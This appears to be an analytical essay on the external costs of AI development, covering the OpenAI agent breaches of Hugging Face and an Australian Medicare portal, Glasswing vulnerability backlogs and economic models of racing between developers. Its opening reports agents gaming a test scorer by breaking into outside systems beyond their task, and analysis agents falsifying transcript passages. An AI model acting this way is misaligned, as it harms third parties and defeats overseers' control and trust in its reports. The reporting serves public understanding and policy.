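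An unintended defect in the test made many of these agents' tasks impossible, so they looked for a way to cheat the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. They already had a way to produce the answers, but expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained them properly. The break-in at Hugging Face therefore grew out of an effort to get around a check that, as far as the investigators understand, OpenAI had never set up. Agents joined in even though they had written in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task.

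The investigation has limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, though the investigators say they note every redaction that matters to their conclusions. They took no fee, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They had to rely on "often-unreliable AI agents" to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small passages that the agents had falsified. This makes the exact counts uncertain, but the main finding doesn't depend on them: hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack nobody had ordered.

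Wijk and colleagues also admit that their drafting and editing were affected by the worry that a company embarrassed by investigators' findings may not invite them back. They stand by their conclusions. But the public learned this much only because OpenAI chose to let them in, and a company that keeps its investigation private can also keep outsiders from learning how much harm it has caused.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it the week before OpenAI said, on July 21, that its models were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation and repairs, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). News coverage mentions no compensation, so Hugging Face seems to have paid for at least part of the cleanup.

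The case establishes that an AI developer's internal testing can harm people outside the company. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI took the risk because others would bear the harm. A company can misjudge a danger even when it would have to pay for all of the damage, and OpenAI did bear some of the harm, since it had to pause its own training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behavior. Failing to act on early warnings would be expected of a firm that bears little of the harm, but also of one that misread the warnings.

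The actual damage is a poor guide to how bad such an accident could be. Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he estimates that the internet takeover he fears could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, at least several times the $30 billion in the worked example. That is a forecast by the head of a rival company, though he says Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents of its own.

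### The Australian Medicare portal

Hugging Face noticed its intruder within days, but the Australian government didn't learn about another OpenAI agent for twelve weeks. OpenAI had given this agent the ordinary job of researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents released in parliament.

On June 19, local time, an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI didn't write to Services Australia, the agency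 responsible for Medicare, until September 10, and it used an inbox meant for security tips from the public.

The government was responsible for some of the delay. Staff at Services Australia first looked at the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on September 23, more than three months after the breach.

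The direct harm was small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, who called the impact "relatively minor" because the data consisted of aggregated statistics and included no individual medical records. The larger cost was the response. Security staff had to confirm the weakness and strengthen the portal, and the government set up a taskforce, commissioned a review and ordered departments to urgently check their outdated computer systems, as CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports. Australian taxpayers bear these costs, and OpenAI had no financial reason to consider them when it started the run.

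When an outsider finds a weakness before a criminal does, the discovery helps the owner only once the owner hears about it. OpenAI had a record of the problem for at least four weeks while Services Australia had none. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologizes for the unauthorized access and the company's response, and offers to help strengthen the country's cyber defenses.

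Both incidents happened during internal training or testing, so a rule that covered only released models would not have applied to either. The inequalities still apply if *G* stands for what the developer gains from running the test. Coase's solution is of little use here, because before the break-ins neither Hugging Face nor Services Australia had any reason to think it should bargain with OpenAI over the security of OpenAI's tests.

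The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls OpenAI's later cooperation constructive, but judges the timing and method of its first disclosure inadequate. The review's reasoning about incentives is close to Pigou's. It argues that because the market rewards companies for developing more capable AI quickly, regulation should create equally strong incentives for safety, with meaningful consequences for harmful conduct.

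The reviewers also recommended that Australia consider making AI developers report safety incidents within a fixed time. On November 10, Albanese said that the government had accepted all 18 recommendations, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). On incident reporting, this commits the government only to considering a requirement.

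## The costs of moving fast

OpenAI's agents harmed outsiders by breaking into their systems. Even when every model behaves as its maker intended, AI can harm outsiders by improving faster than they can adapt. Software maintainers need time to repair the flaws a new model can find, displaced workers to learn another job, and courts and agencies to work out how existing law applies. A capability does more damage if it arrives before they have adjusted than if it arrives a few years later.

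The pace externality is the cost that the speed of AI progress imposes on others, beyond the effects of any one product. In the earlier inequality, the harm *H* was fixed. Here it shrinks as outsiders prepare, so the same model might be worth releasing next year but not now. A developer that releases it now earns an extra year of revenue and pays for little of the overtime, retraining and rule changes that follow. Charging it for the rest would be difficult, because several developers contribute to the same rush.

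### How a backlog builds

Suppose AI tools find 100 flaws a month in a piece of software and its maintainers can fix 60. The backlog grows by 40 a month, so after a year 480 flaws are open. If the tools then found nothing more, the maintainers would need another eight months to catch up, and flaws would have waited an average of four months to be fixed.

If the tools found the same 1,200 flaws over two years instead of one, the maintainers would receive 50 a month, which they can handle, and no lasting backlog would form. The flaws and the maintainers are the same in both cases, so the backlog is due entirely to how fast the flaws are found.

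Hiring more maintainers would also solve the problem. But the company that sells the tools has little financial reason to pay them, and many maintainers of widely used software are volunteers.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The best measurements of this so far come from software security. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source projects (whose code anyone may read and reuse) access to its Mythos model so that they can find flaws in critical software before attackers do. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that on CyberGym, an academic test, language models found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

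Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products quietly, so outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project, for which Anthropic publishes a ledger. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, sets out the figures as of November 2:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms had checked | 6,376 |
| Flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
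| Flaws that maintainers had patched | 629 |

Maintainers had thus patched about one in eight of the reported flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 217 fixes. Cornelißen explains that this figure counts only flaws the ledger marks as fixed, while 629 includes every published repair, whether or not the maintainer answered Anthropic's report. Between September 8 and November 2, Anthropic added 11,813 findings and, by the narrower count, 15 fixes. Over the same period, reports to maintainers more than doubled from the 2,096 counted in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

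Much of the delay occurs before a maintainer hears anything. By October, Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of its first 29,000 candidates, and it said the bottleneck was its own human capacity. According to Cornelißen, almost 5,000 reports went without review to projects that had asked for them, which leaves the maintainers to check them.

False alarms also take up maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, spent hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos and ended up with one low-severity flaw. Of 34 later reports that curl published, it rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and was still assessing the other nine. Some of the 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch are duplicates, mistakes or not worth fixing, so that figure is an upper limit on the backlog of dangerous flaws.

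AI can also write patches, and if they were good enough the backlog might disappear. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested how well two models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8, patched six serious flaws under varying instructions. A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and left the program's behavior otherwise unchanged. Both models had low success rates, often closing some routes and missing others. Developers have released stronger models since, so the result may already be out of date.

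Skilled staff with authority over their own systems can evidently fix security issues faster. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports almost 30 times as many fixes as there were patches in open-source projects. The comparison is rough, because the internal issues may have been easier to fix, but it suggests that people, not possible repairs, are in short supply.

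Researchers who find a flaw usually report it privately and wait before publishing it, to give maintainers time to fix it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens that wait from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made on January 1, 2027. The company reasons that the old norms were based on the assumption that people would write the fixes and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw soon. It now sees different searchers finding the same flaws more often, which makes long secrecy less safe.

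That is a good reason to hurry, but it also means that progress in AI has cut the maintainers' deadline by up to two-thirds, whether or not they have more people to do the work. Anthropic acknowledges the added pressure. It offers suggested patches and free scans, and agrees on a timetable with the vendor when a flaw is hard to fix quickly. Developers can help maintainers adjust in these ways, but for now each company decides how much help to give.

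The evidence on actual attacks is more reassuring. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly cataloged flaws it credits to Anthropic. But those 442 are only about 0.5% of the 93,450 flaws cataloged in 2026 by November 9, so they are weak evidence about the rest.

The number of flaws matters as well as the share that attackers exploit. If attackers exploited 1% of all cataloged flaws, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would exploit about 930 of 93,450 flaws, compared with about 470 in a year with half as many. Defenders would have twice as many exploited flaws to fix quickly, even though the share stayed the same. Some attacks also come to light late, and the flaws credited to Anthropic would not include those that attackers find with their own AI.

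### Waiting to learn

Regulators face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait for proof, the harm may already have happened. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models the dilemma as a choice of how quickly an economy should adopt a promising technology that might prove disastrous.

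Each sector in their model can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology will cause a disaster. If it does, the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. A sector should switch once

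extra output now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × (discounted loss if the sector is stuck)

Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so, and *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back. In the numerical example these start at 20%, 5% and 50%, so their product, the yearly chance of being stuck in a disaster, starts at 0.5%. After 20 years without a disaster, updating by Bayes' rule lowers *μ* to about 8% and the yearly chance to about 0.2%.

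The best path is to adopt the new technology slowly at first and speed up as confidence grows. If the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, full adoption takes about 40 years. If it adds 1.8 points, full adoption takes almost 60. The better technology should spread more slowly because its potential damage also grows faster, and with such large benefits still to come, a short delay sacrifices relatively little. But when the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

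In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since the uses that harm society most, such as disinformation on social media, can be profitable. In the model, a separate tax for each sector would correct this. A cruder rule that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen would still improve on an unregulated market.

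The 40 and 60 years aren't forecasts, and the paper stresses how uncertain the numbers are. A more basic doubt is whether learning comes with time alone, however few people use the technology, as it does in the paper's model. Amodei holds nearly the opposite view of AI safety. He writes that trying to solve the alignment risks of 2023's weak models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If he is right, people can't learn much about capable systems until someone builds them, so they would learn little by simply waiting.

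*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models two ways of learning about a technology. In the model, scaling up reveals what the technology does but cannot be undone, while waiting reveals side effects that take time to appear. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the firm has learned or how far the firm's interests differ from society's. The paper proves that the policy with the best worst-case result is a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. A firm that privately learns something alarming can still go slower than the cap.

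They add that slower scaling also gives people time to build defenses, and that their result still holds when this is taken into account. This supports a speed limit as a form of regulation, but not any particular limit, such as the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's November plan. To set the limit well, a regulator would need a sound view of the technology's likely benefits and harms at every stage.

### Workers who cannot wait

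*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) starts from the facts that displaced workers take a long time to move into new work and can borrow little in the meantime. Someone who loses $10,000 this year and gains $11,000 next year comes out ahead if she can borrow at 5%, but she may miss her rent if she can't borrow. Firms weigh this year's profits against next year's at the market interest rate, so they ignore how badly their workers need income during the transition.

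In one economic model, firms automate too fast, even by the standard of a government that cares only about efficiency and not about inequality. When the model is fitted to the US economy, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years without intervention and in 22 years under the best policy. That policy is a tax on automation that starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. The tax does not reduce the final level of automation.

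The overall gain is modest, equivalent to 0.20% of consumption. Workers in automated jobs gain 0.80%, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. Direct payments could replace the tax, but they would have to average about $20,000 per affected worker, far more than the United States budgets for workers displaced by trade.

*Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) describes a problem closer to the software backlog. Displaced workers queue for a limited number of retraining places, and some give up on working altogether when the queue gets long. Doubling the speed of adoption doubles the peak number of people joining the queue each year, even if AI replaces the same number of jobs in the end. In the model, AI should therefore spread more slowly than the market would spread it, but faster in countries that can retrain people quickly. The model assumes that the final extent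 of automation is fixed, which limits the gains from speed and so favors caution.

None of these models measures how AI has affected jobs so far. Beraja and Zorzi fit theirs to the wages of different occupations since 1980, which mostly reflect older machines and software. AI is spreading fast. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used the leading systems every week, and that people had adopted AI faster than the personal computer. But much of that use helps people do their existing jobs, so these figures don't show how many people have lost jobs to AI.

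Amodei calls lasting job loss a "decent possibility" and wants governments to track it with data that companies don't have. He would also slow it with tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and insurance for people who must take lower-paid work, and he accepts that these policies would reduce efficiency somewhat. He wants to give the labor market time for much the same reason as Beraja and Zorzi do, although they would tax automation rather than subsidize jobs.

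### When AI speeds up AI

Recursive self-improvement would make every backlog grow faster. In the software example, suppose maintainers still fix 60 flaws a month, but the number found rises by 10% a month from 100. After a year, about 1,420 flaws would be open instead of 480. Rules would also fall behind. If developers produce a new model generation every six months, a rule that takes an agency 18 months to write is three generations behind when it is finished.

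AI might also speed up the repairs, and in its June blueprint OpenAI asks the government to make defensive capabilities grow faster than offensive ones. That could work where the slow step is writing code, but it would help much less where repairs depend on a court case, a hospital replacing old equipment or a legislature reaching a compromise.

It is hard to tell from what developers have disclosed how much AI has sped up their research. Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code by June, but that does not mean research was going five times as fast. If coding takes 40% of the time in a research project and AI reduces that to nothing, the other 60% remains, so the project goes about 1.7 times as fast. For research to go much faster, AI would also have to choose the experiments, interpret the results and make better use of scarce chips.

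OpenAI wrote in June that policymakers have no reliable way to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement. The company wants CAISI to develop such measures and developers to share their data. Regulators would need these measures to sensibly limit the pace of development. Until they exist, the public has to rely largely on developers' own accounts of how fast they are moving.

### What delay would cost

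Slowing down also harms people, most of whom would never know it. Suppose AI could raise a country's yearly growth from 2% to 3.8%, as in the faster case of Acemoglu and Lensman's example. Starting a year late would lower output by about 1.7% in every later year. For an economy of $30 trillion, that is about $500 billion a year. Preventing a few incidents like the one at Hugging Face could not justify such a loss, so the case for pacing depends on preventing much larger harms.

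The economist Charles Jones asked how large a catastrophe people should be willing to risk for growth. In his model, as Acemoglu and Lensman summarize it, AI raises the growth rate but has a small chance of causing human extinction. Whether people should use it depends mainly on how averse they are to risk and on whether there is a limit to how much extra consumption can improve their lives.

A simplified example shows why the ceiling matters. Suppose extinction scores 0, life at today's consumption scores 5, and AI would multiply consumption by 50. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the score (5 plus the natural logarithm of the multiple), life with AI scores 8.9, and the gamble is worth taking at any extinction risk below 44%. If the score is instead 6 minus 1 divided by the multiple, it can never rise above 6. Life with AI then scores 5.98, and the highest acceptable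 risk is 16%. Both percentages depend on the arbitrary starting score of 5, but the gap between them depends on whether human welfare has a ceiling, which no test of an AI model could settle.

Jones asks whether to use AI. Deciding how fast to develop it means comparing the benefits lost in a year of delay with the risk the delay removes. Suppose advanced AI would save five million lives a year through better medicine, so that a year's delay would lose those lives. In a world of eight billion people, lowering the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point saves eight million lives on average, even before counting future generations. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.06 percentage points. That should be easy to achieve if researchers use the year well, but an idle year would lose just as many lives without reducing the risk.

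Amodei feels this harm personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He wants AI development to slow down and drug approval to speed up. A drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process, and he expects AI to overload that process with new candidates. He proposes that regulators prepare to accept computer predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests, and simulated comparison groups in place of some trial patients.

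The two positions are more compatible than they first appear. If regulators can approve only so many drugs a year, faster AI mostly adds to the queue, and faster approval would bring patients more treatments than a few extra months of AI progress. A trial also exposes a limited number of people to an untested drug and can stop if they fall ill, whereas nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. His argument is weaker where he asks drug regulators to trust AI predictions before those predictions have much of a record, since he also thinks developers don't yet understand their own models well enough. He does say that the evidence must come first and that he doesn't want a wave of "snake-oil drugs".

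Foreign rivals create another difficulty, because a delay helps outsiders only if the capability actually arrives later. If a Chinese developer reaches it on the original date, maintainers and workers gain no time, and the American company has given up its lead. OpenAI accordingly calls protecting America's advantage in computing power "a frontier safety strategy" and asks for stricter controls on chip exports. A bigger lead would give American companies more room to slow down, but it would also make speeding up commercially safer, and export controls don't determine which they choose. Competition at home creates the same problem on a smaller scale. A developer that slows down alone makes its own customers wait, and everyone else gains time only until a competitor reaches the same capability.

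## Why one developer does not slow down alone

AI developers can all prefer to slow down and still not do it, because a company that slows down alone loses business while its rivals carry on. Axios calls this "the classic prisoner's dilemma". In the original puzzle, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both keep quiet than if they both betray.

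### Two developers, one choice

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organization RAND, describe the dilemma using four quantities. They write about two countries, but the arithmetic is the same for two companies. Both are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The first to build it receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives a smaller payoff, *B*. Developers that move at the same speed are equally likely to win. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of winning falls to *x*. Acceleration by either lowers both payoffs by *c*, the expected damage from less safe AI.

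For illustration, let *A* be 100, *B* 20, *x* 25% and *c* 10. Each cell gives Developer 1's expected payoff, then Developer 2's.

| | Developer 2 is careful | Developer 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 is careful | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| Developer 1 accelerates | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

If Developer 2 is careful, Developer 1 gets 70 by accelerating and 60 by being careful. If Developer 2 accelerates, Developer 1 gets 50 by accelerating and 30 by being careful. Developer 2 faces the same payoffs, so both accelerate and get 50 each, when they could have had 60 each by both being careful.

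A rule that forced both developers to be careful would make each better off by 10. This is the strongest reason for a developer to want a rule that applies to itself, and it holds even if the developer doesn't care about the public. A developer would do even better under a rule that bound only its rival, because it would then get 70.

The dilemma exists only while (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. In the example the left side is 20. If the expected damage, *c*, rises from 10 to 30, two careful developers still get 60 each, but a lone accelerator gets only 50, so neither gains by accelerating while its rival is careful. A developer that expects its rival to accelerate will still accelerate too, since it gets 30 that way and 10 by being careful. Economists call this a coordination game. It is stable for both developers to be careful or for both to accelerate, and they need only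 enough trust in each other to reach the better outcome.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to the chance of catastrophe. Suppose winning is worth *W*, a catastrophe is a loss of *D*, and a developer that builds has a probability *q* of causing one. Building while the rival pauses is then worthwhile only if *q* is below *W* / (*W* + *D*). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. Amodei and Musk have both put the probability at 10% or more, so by their own estimates they may have reason to stop if their rivals do, but lack assurance that their rivals will.

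That conclusion assumes that a company weighs a catastrophe as heavily as humanity would. A company that cares only about profit can lose no more than its own value, so *D* is much smaller and the threshold is much higher. The same race can therefore be a prisoner's dilemma for the shareholders even if it is a coordination game for a chief executive who fears a catastrophe.

### More rivals, and what they know

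In practice, more than two companies are racing, and each chooses how careful to be, not just whether to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early mathematical model of such a race. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which turns out well with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

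The teams also have a level of enmity, *e*. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, each team chooses

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Teams thus take less care when they have more rivals or dislike them more. They take more care when *µ* is high, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

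The formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 2 and *e* is 1:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous here. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind reduces safety to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*. If *e* is 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a safety level of 0.5, and a lead of 1 gives full safety.

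The teams in this model choose once and never react to one another. That matters for the result about information, since watching a rival is useful mainly for responding to what it does.

### A race with dates and probabilities

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a period of recursive self-improvement that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

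Each company divides its computing power, or compute, between serving customers, safety research and capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%. The company chooses the share *x* for capability research, and customers get the rest. Total compute doubles every six months whatever *x* is.

The pace of progress is proportional to the square root of the compute used for capability research, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. Better models also help with the research, which makes it ten times as productive at the end as at the start. A company that puts 50% of its compute into capability research takes 18 months to finish and makes half of its progress in the last three months.

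For any other constant share, the arrival time *T* in months follows from

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(50% / *x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

If the company halves its research share to 25%, the square root is about 1.414 and the last bracket is 1.828, so the right side is 3.586. This equals 2 to the power 1.842, which puts arrival at 12 × 1.842 = 22.1 months. Halving the research share delays arrival by only about four months, because the slower company has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage.

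Danger comes from two sources: having a model of a given capability in use, and training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. At any moment the rate of catastrophe is

(danger of holding the model + danger of advancing × speed of advance) × *e*^(−*S*)

In this formula, *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research adds about 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the danger at every later stage by roughly 64%. A pause removes the danger of advancing, but the danger from the existing AI system shrinks only as safety knowledge grows. If safety research added nothing to *S*, slowing down would only prolong exposure to that danger, and nobody in the model would do it.

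A catastrophe at any company ruins all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each company keeps its ordinary business, and one also wins a prize worth three times as much as that business. A year's head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival to the prize by about 2.5, so a company one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning it.

Each company then works out how much another month of delay must reduce the danger to be worthwhile. Three companies acting as one would accept the month if it lowered the cumulative hazard (the danger added up over the whole period) by 0.25 hundredths, just enough to make up for receiving their profits later. A company in the race requires a reduction of 8.3 hundredths, 33 times as much. It requires an extra 0.5 hundredths because it bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and an extra 7.5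 hundredths because delay reduces its chance of winning the prize.

### What the race adds to the danger

Gan compares the race with a common rule that sets the same research share for every company to maximize their joint payoff. He also removes the two causes of racing one at a time. First, companies still compete separately, but speed no longer affects who wins the prize. Then the contest remains, but each company counts all of the danger from its own research.

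| | Compute for capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Contest, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | about 37 | 33% |
| No contest, but each counts a third of the danger it adds | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The common rule lowers risk by 69 percentage points. If the contest is removed first, it accounts for 63 of those points, or 91%. If the hazard externality (the two-thirds of the danger that falls on rivals) is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39%. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%.

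The two causes multiply each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger behaves as though every benefit of speed, including the chance of winning the prize, were three times as large. Neither cause alone would lead a company to put half its compute into capability research.

One company slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds every company. If one of the model's three companies cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its compute, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the common rule achieves. The careful company would finish about four years after its rivals, and by the model's formula its chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to roughly 1%.

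When one company slows down a little, its rivals don't always slow down too. If the prize is small compared with the companies' ordinary business, they speed up.

Open publication could, in the ideal case, slow companies to the pace of the common rule without anyone ordering them to. If every company published every capability finding at once, nobody could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. The hazard externality would also disappear, because a company that did more research would advance everyone's models together, and the danger it bore would grow in proportion to the time it saved.

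In practice, publication is late and incomplete, so secrecy still gives some advantage. Gan adds that foreign rivals would also read the findings. He considers only catastrophes caused by a loss of control over AI, and leaves out criminals who might use a published method.

### How much the numbers can bear

These are scenario figures, not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing companies put half their compute into capability research, then calculates how much a head start must matter for that choice to be rational. The model therefore shows how strong an incentive the prize would have to be for companies to race this hard despite so much danger, but it can't establish that the prize drives the race.

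If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule still lowers the risk to 3.8%. But in that case competition between companies accounts for only 44% of the gap on average, and their disregard for the danger they impose on others becomes the larger cause.

The fit fails altogether if the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, because discounting and the hazard externality would then push companies past the 50% share even without a prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, although they don't assume development at full speed.

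The fit also fails if the period lasts less than about 13 months. Each month of holding a dangerous model is then so risky that hurrying through the period avoids a lot of risk, and a company does better by either nearly stopping or moving as fast as it can. This is awkward because many advocates of pacing fear very fast progress most.

The 69 months are not a recommended schedule either. The common rule serves the companies' joint interest and leaves out the interests of patients waiting for a drug and members of the public whom a catastrophe would harm. Companies in the model also earn nothing from customers along the way, and they keep the same research share throughout, so they can't react when a rival pulls ahead.

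### When racing stops by itself

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can react to each other by continually choosing how fast to advance, at a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. While the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, a disaster can strike and end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit rises at rate *α* with its own progress and falls at rate *β* with its rival's.

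What happens depends on the rate of disaster that the firms would face by racing:

| Rate of disaster | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*) | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*) × *α* | Only pacing |

With *α* at 2, *β* at 1 and *g* at one half, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a rate of 0.9, two level firms would each earn 0.400 if both paced forever and 0.345 if both raced, measured against their current profit. But a firm slightly ahead earns only 0.340 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, so it races too. Neither firm can bring about the pacing they both prefer by slowing down first.

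At higher rates of disaster, a firm in the model slows down just to protect its own profits. Some of the industry's restraint may therefore not need a law. But these firms consider only their own profits, so they could keep racing even when the danger is far too large for society.

Whether firms race also depends on timing. Once capability is far enough above the safety threshold, firms would lose more by waiting for safety to catch up than they are willing to accept, so they race, even though they would have paced themselves if they had started earlier.

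Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm hide its progress until it releases a product. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead before its rival can respond. With *g* at one half and a release delay of six months, that lead could equal three months' work at full speed. Pacing survives any delay when the danger is high enough, but in the middle range of danger it survives only if the delay is short enough.

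This reverses the warning about information in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Teams in that model choose only once, so they can use knowledge of their rivals only to decide how much risk to take. When firms interact repeatedly, they can use that knowledge to punish cheating, and the prospect of punishment deters it. Developers watch each other's releases and keep adjusting their plans, so the model with repeated interaction seems closer to their situation.

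*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, the industry shifts resources toward speed as the number of firms grows, and above a critical number, firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative.

A simple example shows how it can be rational for a developer not to slow down alone. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, every firm loses 200 in a catastrophe, and the probability of catastrophe is 40%. Building AGI is then worth 60 − 80 = −20 on average, so everybody would be better off if nobody built it. But if nine other firms are racing, a tenth that stays out still loses 80 on average. If it joins, its one-in-ten chance of a prize worth 60 on average reduces that expected loss to 74.

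In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda says firms race "because other firms are racing". Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support common rules because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. On this account, a chief executive can sincerely warn about AI, spend billions on building it and ask to be regulated.

The two models give different results when danger is high because one firm has more influence in one model than in the other. When two firms are racing and each watches the other, a pause by the leader can lower the total risk and lead the rival to pause too. When ten firms are racing, one dropping out changes very little. The actual frontier is somewhere between these cases, with five large American developers and several in China.

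### Why rivals cannot simply agree

Companies that would all gain from a slower race could sign a contract to slow down. The most immediate obstacle is antitrust law, which may treat such a contract as an illegal agreement to produce less.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to AI services sued in a federal court in California on September 18, within a week of Amodei's essay. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, and they argue that a coordinated slowdown reduces the value of what those subscribers buy. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly agreed with Amodei on the day his essay appeared.

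Public praise for an essay falls short of a contract, and American courts generally require evidence that rivals actually agreed, not just that they acted alike. But even a weak case is expensive to defend, and a signed pacing agreement would give future plaintiffs the evidence that the current ones may lack.

The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). This helps explain why developers ask governments to regulate them. If Congress limits the pace of AI development, each company can obey the law without making a deal with a competitor.

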